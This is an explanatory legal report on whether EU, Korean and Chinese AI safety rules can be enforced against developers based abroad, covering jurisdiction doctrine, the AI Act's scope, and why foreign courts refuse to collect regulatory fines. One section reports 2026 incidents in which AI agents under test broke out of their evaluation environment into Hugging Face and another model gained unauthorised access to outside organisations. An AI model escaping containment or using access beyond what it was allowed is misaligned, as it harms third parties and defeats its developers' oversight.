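# Whether national AI safety rules can bind developers headquartered in other jurisdictions

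## What does it take for one country's rules to bind a company in another?

National AI safety rules are laws and official decisions that set conditions on how companies build, test and offer AI systems. Governments write them for their own territory, but the companies affected are often headquartered elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers foreign developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, about safety incidents.

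Even if EU rules apply to those two companies, the Commission might not be able to make them comply if they refused. That depends on what each company has in Europe and on what American courts and officials would do. A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters. The regulating state is the country, or the EU, that wants its rules obeyed.

### Making law, judging and compelling

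Jurisdiction is a state's lawful authority over people, property and conduct. Lawyers divide it into three powers, and a 2006 United Nations secretariat paper for the International Law Commission gives the usual definitions. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to adopt rules that govern given persons or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to determine the parties' rights under those rules in a particular case. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to make people comply. Each power has different limits, partly because a statute that merely mentions foreigners interferes less with another country than a trial or a seizure does.

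The standard authority on those limits is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

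France argued that a state may try a foreigner for what he did abroad only if a rule of international law permits it, while Turkey argued that a state may do so unless a rule forbids it. On 7 September 1927 the court sided with Turkey. It held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to legislate about people and events abroad and to let their own courts hear such cases. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a custom or a treaty allows it.

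Turkey could try Demons because he had come ashore in Constantinople. If the Lotus had returned to a French port, Turkey would have been just as free under international law to legislate about the collision, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there without French consent.

Later practice has put more conditions on states' freedom to legislate. The United Nations paper lists several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct abroad, including the nationality of the person who acts and a threat to the state's fundamental interests. It finds that all of them involve a sufficient connection between the state and what it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, describes a similar test in the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law, which requires a "genuine connection". He regrets that the drafters did not define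 the term further, and asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account would be enough.

The most natural basis for applying AI rules to foreign companies is the effects doctrine, under which a state may regulate a foreigner's conduct abroad if that conduct has a substantial effect at home. A chatbot with millions of users in a country probably meets that test, but a model that only a handful of residents download is a harder case. Meeting the test also matters for enforcement, because a state can validly enforce a law only if it had the authority to make it. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, an expert study for the board of EU data protection authorities, applied this reasoning to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which covers foreign companies that target people in the EU whether or not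 the effect there is substantial. Kastlová called this reach controversial at best and warned that it would make foreign countries more likely to refuse to cooperate.

The limits on enforcement are much less disputed. One state's officials may not perform official acts in another state without its consent. Christopher Kuner, a data protection scholar whom Kastlová quotes, adds that this holds even when the person or company under investigation agrees. On that view, a Commission inspector could not examine a developer's files in San Francisco with only the company's permission, because the United States would also have to consent. States sometimes give such consent. The Netherlands, for example, let a Scottish court sit on its territory to try the Lockerbie bombing case.

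Judging a case falls somewhere between making a rule and enforcing it. A court or regulator can apply its own law, from within its own country, to decide a case against a foreign company that has no presence there. The decision has full force in that country, but elsewhere it has only the force that other states choose to give it.

### What a fine, an order and a licensing condition depend on

Regulators have three main instruments against AI developers, and they fail for different reasons.

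An administrative fine is a financial penalty imposed by a regulator rather than a criminal court. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. But if the developer refuses to pay, the regulator can collect the fine only from money or property within its reach, such as a bank balance, a building, or a sum that a local customer owes the developer.

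An order requires the developer to do something or to stop, for example to hand over documents, run a test or withdraw a model. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An order depends on the developer's obedience, since the documents, the model and the engineers may all be abroad, where European officials can't seize them. Regulators therefore tend to back their orders with the threat of a fine or a block on the service, but that threat gives an order little force against a developer that has nothing to lose in the regulating state.

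With a licensing condition, the state forbids an activity unless it has given permission, and attaches terms to that permission. The developer has to apply, so the state does not have to pursue it abroad. This works only if the state can withhold something the developer wants, such as entry to a market, a supply of chips or permission to export.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreigners on the company's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser report in the online publication Lawfare that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time and withdrew the models for everyone. In this case, a government was regulating a developer based in its own country.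 A foreign government that wanted the same result would have had to use whatever it controlled itself, which for most governments means access to their own users.

### Where a regulator can turn when a company refuses

If a foreign developer ignores a fine or an order, the regulating state can act on what lies within its own territory, ask a court in the developer's home state for help, or persuade that state's government to step in.

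Acting at home is the simplest course, since the regulating state's own law governs every step. Kastlová leaves such cases out of her study for that reason: where a company has property in the EU that the authorities can seize, they can proceed under local law. The difficulty is often whose property it is. Company law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons. Each owns its own assets and owes its own debts, even if the parent holds every share. (A branch is different: it is simply the parent company doing business in another place.)

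The English Court of Appeal's decision in *Adams and Others v. Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990) shows how far this separation can protect a parent. Cape, an English company, headed a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through an Illinois subsidiary. When 206 people sued over asbestos exposure at a Texas factory, Cape stayed away from the trial, let the federal court in Texas enter a default judgment of more than $15 million, and prepared to resist enforcement in England. It also closed the Illinois subsidiary and arranged for a new company to take over the marketing.

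The English judges refused to enforce the award. They held that a foreign company is present in a country only if it has carried on its own business there from a fixed place, or if a representative has carried on the company's business from one. The Illinois firms had mostly been running their own businesses rather than Cape's. Cape was entitled to arrange its affairs to reduce the risk of American lawsuits, and the judges would not treat Cape and the Illinois firms as one company. They also objected that the Texas court had fixed the damages without evidence about the individual claimants, so the legal separation between the companies was not the only ground for the result.

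*Adams* concerned damages and whether a Texas court had authority over an English parent. But the same principle is an obstacle for a regulator that has fined an American parent and wants to collect from its European subsidiary's bank account, because the money belongs to the subsidiary. The regulator has a better chance of reaching the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any money the subsidiary owes the parent. Legislators can also write a statute that makes the local subsidiary liable in its own right.

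If a developer has no assets in the country regulating it, that country has to rely on courts where the developer does have assets. In the classic American case, a New York firm with a storehouse in Paris lost a French lawsuit over unpaid bills and withdrew its assets from France, so the winning side had to sue again in New York to collect about $195,000, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2025). In 1895 the US Supreme Court declined to treat the French judgment as conclusive because French courts would not have treated an American judgment that way. State law now governs the enforcement of foreign judgments in the US, and most states have dropped the reciprocity requirement.

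A winner in that position needs a court to recognise and enforce the foreign judgment. Recognising a judgment means accepting it as valid, and enforcing it means carrying it out by local means, such as seizing a bank account. Sometimes only recognition is needed, as when a defendant who won abroad asks a court to recognise the judgment simply to stop the other side from suing again.

The Court of Appeal explained in *Servis-Terminal LLC v Valeriy Ernestovich Drelle* (2025) that a foreign judgment has no direct operation in England. Unless a statute provides a shortcut, the creditor has to bring a fresh claim and win an English judgment, which the authorities then enforce. The judge does not normally retry the dispute, but does check whether the foreign court had jurisdiction by English standards and whether fraud, unfair procedure or public policy is a reason to refuse. The penal and revenue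 rule is a further major obstacle for AI regulators, because under it courts do not collect another state's penalties or taxes unless a statute or treaty requires them to.

All of this rests on comity, the respect that a court may choose to give a foreign state's acts but is not obliged to. In *Hilton v. Guyot*, the Supreme Court placed comity somewhere between "absolute obligation" and "mere courtesy and good will". The 2018 restatement defines it more clearly, as deference that international law does not require. A court can therefore refuse a request from a foreign regulator that relies on comity, and may weigh the rights of its own citizens when deciding.

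The remaining possibility is for the company's home government to act. Its agencies have powers there that a foreign regulator lacks, including the power to compel a company to produce documents. Kastlová writes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and privacy law, is generally the best agency for European data protection authorities to approach. Its help is voluntary, though, and it can use only the powers that American law gives it.

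Both of these last routes depend on the developer's home state, which for leading AI developers is usually the United States or China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The index assigns models to countries by the institutions of the people who wrote the accompanying papers, so the count is only a rough guide to company headquarters. But the companies with the most models, OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11), are also based in those two countries. The willingness of American and Chinese courts and officials to help a foreign regulator therefore matters far more than the law of any other home state.

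### Three meanings of "bind"

Saying that a rule binds a foreign company may mean only that the company is legally subject to it, in that the rule's terms cover the company and the regulating state's own courts would agree. This requires only prescriptive jurisdiction. For example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, which Kastlová describes as a US-based company, €525,000 for failing to appoint a representative in the EU. In the authority's view, the company broke a legal duty, even if the fine is never collected.

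"Binding" may also mean that the company is compelled in practice. If it refuses to comply, some authority can impose a penalty it cannot escape, by taking its property, shutting it out of a market or denying it a permit. This requires enforcement jurisdiction, so the regulating state needs either something within its own territory to act against or the cooperation of the company's home state.

A company that nobody could force to comply may still choose to, because it cares about its reputation or its customers insist. Kuner thinks the GDPR's reach over companies with no European presence mainly serves to warn them that handling Europeans' data has legal consequences. Dan Svantesson, another scholar of internet jurisdiction, calls this "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that such rules can still influence behaviour through reputation. Kastlová is more worried that provisions no one can enforce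 may discredit the law that contains them.

There is no sharp line between compulsion and choice. A developer that pays a fine so it can keep selling in Europe has made a business decision, but under pressure. The useful test is what would have happened if it had refused. The developer was practically compelled if the regulating state could then have taken or withheld something worth more to it than the cost of complying, and it complied by choice if little would have happened. Compliance alone doesn't show which it was, because a developer that answers the AI Office's questions may fear a fine or may simply prefer to stay on good terms with the regulator.

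## Which foreign AI developers and activities do national rules claim to cover?

National AI rules usually apply to any foreign company that supplies AI to people in the country. The EU AI Act is the most detailed example. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. It did not change the provisions on territorial scope, testing before release or fines for model providers.

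### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model is the trained software itself, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The two have different duties and regulators. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities handle most of the enforcement for systems, while only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

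Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that runs its model on servers in Iowa and sells access to customers in Spain is therefore a provider under the Act. There is no minimum number of users or amount of revenue.

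For AI systems, Article 2 also covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority) when the system's output "is used in the Union". Suppose a bank in Madrid sends its job applications to a contractor in India, whose software ranks the candidates. The contractor and the maker of the software both fall under the Act, even if nobody ever offered the software in Europe. The Act's preamble narrows this to output intended for use in the EU, but a preamble only guides interpretation and cannot override the articles. The output clause applies only to systems, so a foreign developer does not take on the duties of a model provider merely because someone in Europe reads what its model wrote.

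The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, as Huxiu's Chinese commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out.

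A model provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market (Article 54 of the EU AI Act). The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and give the AI Office what it needs to verify compliance. The AI Office can deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

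Open-source developers do not need a representative if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), along with information on its architecture and use. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A foreign university group that publishes a small open model may therefore have duties under the Act without having anyone in the EU for the AI Office to contact, while a Chinese company that publishes a very large one has to appoint a representative.

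### What the Commission can ask for, and the price of refusing

The Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance under Article 91. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows this access to include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to match or exceed the access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity.

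These powers replaced an arrangement that relied on developers' goodwill. Stan reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The AI Office is not large for its new job. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

Article 101 caps a model provider's fine at 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the cap only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine is three times its annual turnover. Elsewhere the Act applies the lower of two figures to small companies, but it does not do so for fines under Article 101. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

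The Commission can impose such a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act's substantive duties, failing to answer an information request, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out measures the Commission has requested. A developer could therefore incur the maximum fine without releasing an unsafe model. By comparison, a company that gives a national authority misleading information about an AI system faces a fine of at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

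According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request from the Commission, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine for not replying only after that second request. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, claims a wider reach in some respects. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, even if the company has supplied nothing there. Like the EU, Korea requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative, but only large ones. The main thresholds are worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of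 at least one million daily users in Korea. A company that meets any of these and has no address or office in the country must appoint a representative. If the representative breaks the law in carrying out its duties, Korean law treats the company as having done so.

The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, to tell users they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, or to obey a corrective order from the science ministry. The ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The fine is unlikely to be why large foreign developers comply, if they do, because the sum is trivial for a developer large enough to need a Korean representative, and paying a representative for a year could easily cost more.

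China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The rules expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Like EU law, they mainly regulate what a foreign developer supplies rather than its internal research and development.

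### How the effects doctrine developed

The effects doctrine comes largely from antitrust law. In the 1930s Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company, joined a cartel with European producers. The members agreed to limit production, and from 1936 their arrangement also counted sales to the United States. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (*Alcoa*, 1945), a federal appeals court in New York held that American antitrust law applied even though all of this took place outside the United States. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a state may hold foreigners liable for conduct abroad if it has consequences within the state's borders that the state condemns.

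Hand held that US law covered the agreement only if it was intended to affect imports into the United States and actually affected them. Once the government had shown the intention, the company had to prove that there had been no effect. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), a case about London reinsurers, the US Supreme Court described the requirement as an intended and actual "substantial effect" in the United States.

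European judges were slower to accept the idea. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), the Commission had fined pulp producers from Finland, the United States, Canada and elsewhere for coordinating the prices they charged European buyers. The producers replied that they were based outside what was then the European Community and had made any agreement there. The Court of Justice held that what mattered was where they had carried the agreement out. They had done so in the Community by selling there at the coordinated prices, whether or not they used local subsidiaries or agents. That allowed the court to treat the case as one of conduct on European territory, without ruling on the effects doctrine. (It later annulled most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof.)

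The Court of Justice accepted the doctrine in *Intel v Commission* (2017). Part of the case concerned payments by Intel, the American chip maker, to the Chinese computer company Lenovo to delay laptops that used a rival's chips. Intel argued that the chips were for delivery in China and that the arrangement had no sufficient link with Europe. The court held that EU competition law applies to conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. It held that probable effects are enough, and it considered the Lenovo agreements as part of Intel's overall strategy to shut out its rival.

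### Does the AI Act claim too much?

The main clause of the AI Act hardly depends on the effects doctrine, because a foreign developer that supplies a model to European customers is acting in Europe, much as the pulp producers were when they sold there. Covering foreign suppliers also makes practical sense. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the Act by moving its headquarters out of the EU and keep selling to the same customers, while its European competitors bore the cost of complying.

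One objection, which Kastlová raises against the GDPR, is that targeting people in a market is a weaker connection to that market than having a substantial effect on it. She accepts that the GDPR's broad reach makes sense as policy, but she objects partly because it leaves regulators to work out which claims over foreign companies they can enforce. She thinks the legislature should have considered that before it passed the law.

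The AI Act is open to the same criticism, since it has no threshold for the size of a provider's European business. The criticism is weak when the Act is applied to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which have many European customers, but stronger when it is applied to a small foreign company with only a few users in Europe. The output clause is the most open to this criticism, because a single use of a foreign system's output in the EU could bring the system's maker under the Act even if the maker sold nothing there. A court outside Europe that wanted to treat EU rules as excessive would probably find its best examples in cases like these.

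### The first requests, and agents that broke out of testing

The Commission's first use of its new powers raised a different question about scope. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running code) when they broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

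The Hugging Face case became public only days before the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Model providers' duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission had been unable to investigate or fine anyone for breaking them.

Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about safety and security, but that the Commission had not written to every provider. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Huxiu dates the news to 29 August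 and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about systemic risk, probably conflating the two sets of letters.

Virkkunen's own speeches, two of which Constantin (2026) quotes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, are the better guide. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", but she did not name any companies.

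The companies' names come from press reports. On 12 October, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried an agency report that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the investigation to the break-ins. According to the summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. The Commission has requested information but has not found that either company broke the Act.

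Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can investigate, because the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it had escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that Hugging Face operates globally, that the incident affected EU customers, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

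The Act's wording favours Scannell. Placing a model on the market and putting a system into service both require someone to supply the model or system, and a company does not supply an agent that escapes against its wishes. Putting into service also means use for the system's intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was presumably not part of that purpose.

The Commission's best textual argument may be that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred, and an agent with a route to the open internet is arguably no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition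 well. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the Commission still has to show that some duty in the Act applied to the model.

The virus comparison is an argument from effects. Under a test like the one in *Intel*, international law might well allow the EU to regulate foreign experiments that foreseeably cause substantial damage in Europe. But regulators can enforce only enacted law, and the EU legislature tied model providers' duties to supply on the market. The Korean Act, which covers conduct abroad that affects users in Korea, would be easier to apply to an escaped agent, though the heaviest penalty would be a $20,000 fine. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the existing EU rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

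### Models that a developer keeps to itself

If Scannell is right, a developer could use a powerful model inside its own offices in California indefinitely without any obligations under the EU's rules on models, as long as it never supplied that model to anyone in Europe. That would leave a significant gap, because a model that isn't on sale can still break into someone's computers.

The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could rely on that statement, but it would be asking judges to find a duty in the preamble that the articles do not clearly contain. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within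 two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic risk threshold, which can happen before training is finished. This suggests that the legislature meant to regulate some activity before release. However, the duty applies to providers, which the Act defines as companies that place their models on the market.

European rules could also cover AI that a foreign developer uses only internally. The definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so an American developer that gives an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin may have put an AI system into service there. The output clause might also apply if a system used only in California writes material for use in Europe. In both cases, the developer would be subject to the rules on systems, which mostly cover prohibited practices, high-risk uses such as recruitment, and transparency.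 Neither use would trigger the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is part of the rules on models.

The developer's home state can regulate development more directly. Huxiu notes that the computing-power threshold in California's SB 53 includes the power used to retrain a model, and that an Illinois law lists development among the activities it covers. Most disclosure duties in these laws begin with deployment, but the laws also cover internal use indirectly, through risk assessments and yearly outside audits.

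For now, the AI Office can best learn how a developer handles unreleased models by asking about the models it already sells in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models there and must keep them secure, so the AI Office can ask how each company contains and monitors them. The answers are likely to describe the same staff, computers and safeguards that the company uses to test unreleased models. The AI Office could not ask these questions of a developer with no European customers. If one of that developer's agents escaped and damaged a European company, the victim would have to rely on the criminal law on hacking or sue for damages.

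## Will a court in the developer's home country collect a foreign regulator's fine?

If the Commission fined an American developer under the AI Act, and the developer refused to pay and owned nothing in Europe, the Commission would have to ask an American court to collect the money. The court would almost certainly refuse. Kastlová concluded that data protection fines were very likely unenforceable in the United States, and knew of no case in which an American court had enforced another country's penalty out of comity.

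The penal and revenue rule bars courts from enforcing foreign fines and taxes, but it does not bar every claim for money that a foreign regulator might bring.

### How the rule began

The rule on taxes goes back to at least 1729, when an English court refused to enforce a Scottish tax debt. Its best-known statement came in 1775, in *Holman v Johnson*, where a Dunkirk merchant sued for the price of tea he had sold to a buyer who planned to smuggle it into England. Lord Mansfield ruled for the merchant and remarked that no country takes notice of another's revenue laws. Later judges relied on that remark in cases about collecting foreign taxes, although *Holman* was not such a case.

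The rule on penalties has a similar slogan, from Chief Justice John Marshall's 1825 opinion in *The Antelope*, a US Supreme Court case about a captured slave ship: "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Neither judge gave much of a reason. *Improving Cross-Border Compliance by Applying Foreign Public Law in State-As-Party Cases* (Hemler, 2021) observes that courts used to think the rule too obvious to need one.

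### What American courts count as a penalty

American courts still distinguish a penalty from an ordinary debt by the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York statute made company officers who signed a false certificate about the company's capital liable for all its debts. Huntington, a creditor, won a New York judgment against Attrill under that statute and tried to collect it in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused because it considered the judgment penal.

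The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the purpose of the law was to punish "an offense against the public justice of the state" or to give a private remedy to a person injured by the wrongful act. The New York statute was harsh on Attrill, but the money went to a creditor. Huntington also pursued Attrill in Ontario, where the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, reached the same conclusion in 1893.

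A court asked to enforce a foreign law decides for itself whether that law is penal, so the EU can't settle the question by calling its fines administrative.

Most American states have since put the rule into a statute. The usual model is the *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2005), drafted for the states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). The act generally requires courts to recognise a foreign judgment that grants or denies a sum of money and is final, conclusive and enforceable where it was issued. Section 3(b) excludes judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties, and family law judgments.

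According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, updated in May 2026, 29 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the 2005 act. Another nine have a 1962 version, which also excludes taxes and fines, and the other twelve rely on case law. California, where many AI developers have their offices, and Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have both adopted the 2005 act.

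The exclusion does not forbid a court to enforce a fine, because Section 11 lets judges recognise an excluded judgment out of comity or on some other ground. The limits of that freedom are less clear. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement said that courts "are not required" to enforce foreign fines. Section 489 of the 2018 restatement says that they "do not", unless a statute or an international agreement authorises them to. Restatements summarise the law but don't bind judges, so a court could still take the older view.

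The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, considered that possibility in its *Commentary on Enforceability of GDPR in U.S. Courts* (2021). It thought a court might conceivably enforce a European fine on this basis, but found no American court that had made anyone pay a fine to a foreign government body without a treaty requiring it.

### England, China and France

The leading English case is *Government of India v Taylor* (1955). A company registered in Britain had run an electricity business in Delhi, sold it to the Indian government and gone into liquidation in London. India claimed unpaid tax from the liquidator. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected the claim. Some judges reasoned that collecting tax is an act of sovereign authority, which one state may not perform in another's territory.

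The Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act 1933 also excludes fines. It lets people with judgments from certain countries register them in England, unless the sum is payable "in respect of a fine or other penalty".

English courts may also refuse to enforce more kinds of foreign claims than American courts do. Dicey's treatise on the conflict of laws, quoted in Tax Notes (2022), says that English courts will not enforce a foreign state's penal, revenue "or other public law". Read literally, that phrase could cover almost anything a regulator does. Kastlová notes that no American case has extended the rule to public law in general.

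In *Iran v Barakat* (2007), the English Court of Appeal limited the bar on enforcing foreign public law to claims in which a foreign state exercises or asserts a sovereign right. Iran wanted a London gallery to hand over antiquities that, it said, had come from illegal excavations. The gallery replied that Iran was trying to enforce its public law. The bar did not apply because Iran was claiming the objects as their owner, as any owner could, even though it owned them under a public statute. A regulator could likewise sue in England to recover equipment it had lent a developer, but not to collect a fine, which only a public authority can impose.

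Chinese law leads to a similar result for different reasons. Under Article 299 of the Civil Procedure Law, in the version in force since January 2024, a Chinese court can recognise a foreign court's judgment on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity. It must refuse if the judgment violates basic principles of Chinese law or harms the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. The article covers only court judgments, so it would not apply to a decision by the Commission. A European court's judgment upholding the fine would still have to pass the reciprocity and sovereignty tests. The Supreme People's Court has also advised judges that they may refuse the part of a foreign damages award that clearly exceeds the actual loss. A fine compensates no loss, so a Chinese court would probably refuse to enforce it.

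Countries differ on which foreign penalties their courts will enforce. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, France's highest civil court did not treat a financial penalty for contempt of an American court as an unenforceable criminal judgment in the *Blech* case. But contempt penalties enforce a court's orders in a lawsuit, so the case is little evidence of how a court would treat a regulator's fine.

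### An AI Act fine in a California court

Imagine a developer incorporated in Delaware, with offices in San Francisco, that sells chatbot subscriptions to Europeans through its website and has no property in Europe. The Commission fines it €10 million for refusing access to a model and sues in California to collect. The analysis would be similar in Delaware, which has the same uniform act.

US courts have sometimes given effect to decisions by foreign bodies that are not courts, so a developer might not escape a fine by arguing that the Commission is not a court and its decision is not a judgment. Under NCCUSL's official comments, "any competent government tribunal" can count as a court if it adjudicates. In 1962 a New York court enforced a German administrative order to repay a compensation award, because the recipient could have challenged the order in court but had not. In 1989 New Hampshire's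 Supreme Court gave effect to a Canadian body's decision to revoke a teacher's licence. The Commission may look less like a tribunal than these bodies, since it both investigates and decides a case, but a developer can appeal its fines to the EU's courts. Kastlová still advises European authorities to have a court confirm their decisions.

European law determines whether the fine is final. A developer has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. If it misses that deadline, it can no longer contest the fine, and the EU treaties make Commission decisions that impose payments enforceable in the member states. If the developer appeals, the California judge can pause the collection case until the appeal is over.

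The Commission's claim would fail because the court would treat the fine as penal. Section 3(c) of the uniform act requires the party seeking recognition to prove that the act applies, so the Commission would have to show that its €10 million is not a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act calls the payment a fine and requires it to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The GDPR uses the same three words, and the *Commentary on Enforceability of GDPR in U.S. Courts* cites them, along with the GDPR's list of aggravating factors, as evidence that GDPR fines are punitive. The money would also not go to anyone the developer had harmed.

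Getting a European court to uphold the fine would not help much. According to the *Commentary*, the exclusion will probably apply even if a court judgment incorporates the fine, and a judge's approval does not turn a penalty into compensation. The remaining basis for enforcement is comity, but in the Yahoo litigation of 2006, a federal appeals court said that California's case law bars foreign fines just as its statute does.

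Even if a court declined to apply the penal rule, the developer would have three more defences. It could argue that the proceedings in Europe were unfair, but American courts require only basic fairness, not procedures like their own. The lack of a jury, for example, is no reason to refuse enforcement. The developer could also object that the Commission had acted as both investigator and judge in its case, but the availability of a full appeal to independent judges would be a strong answer.

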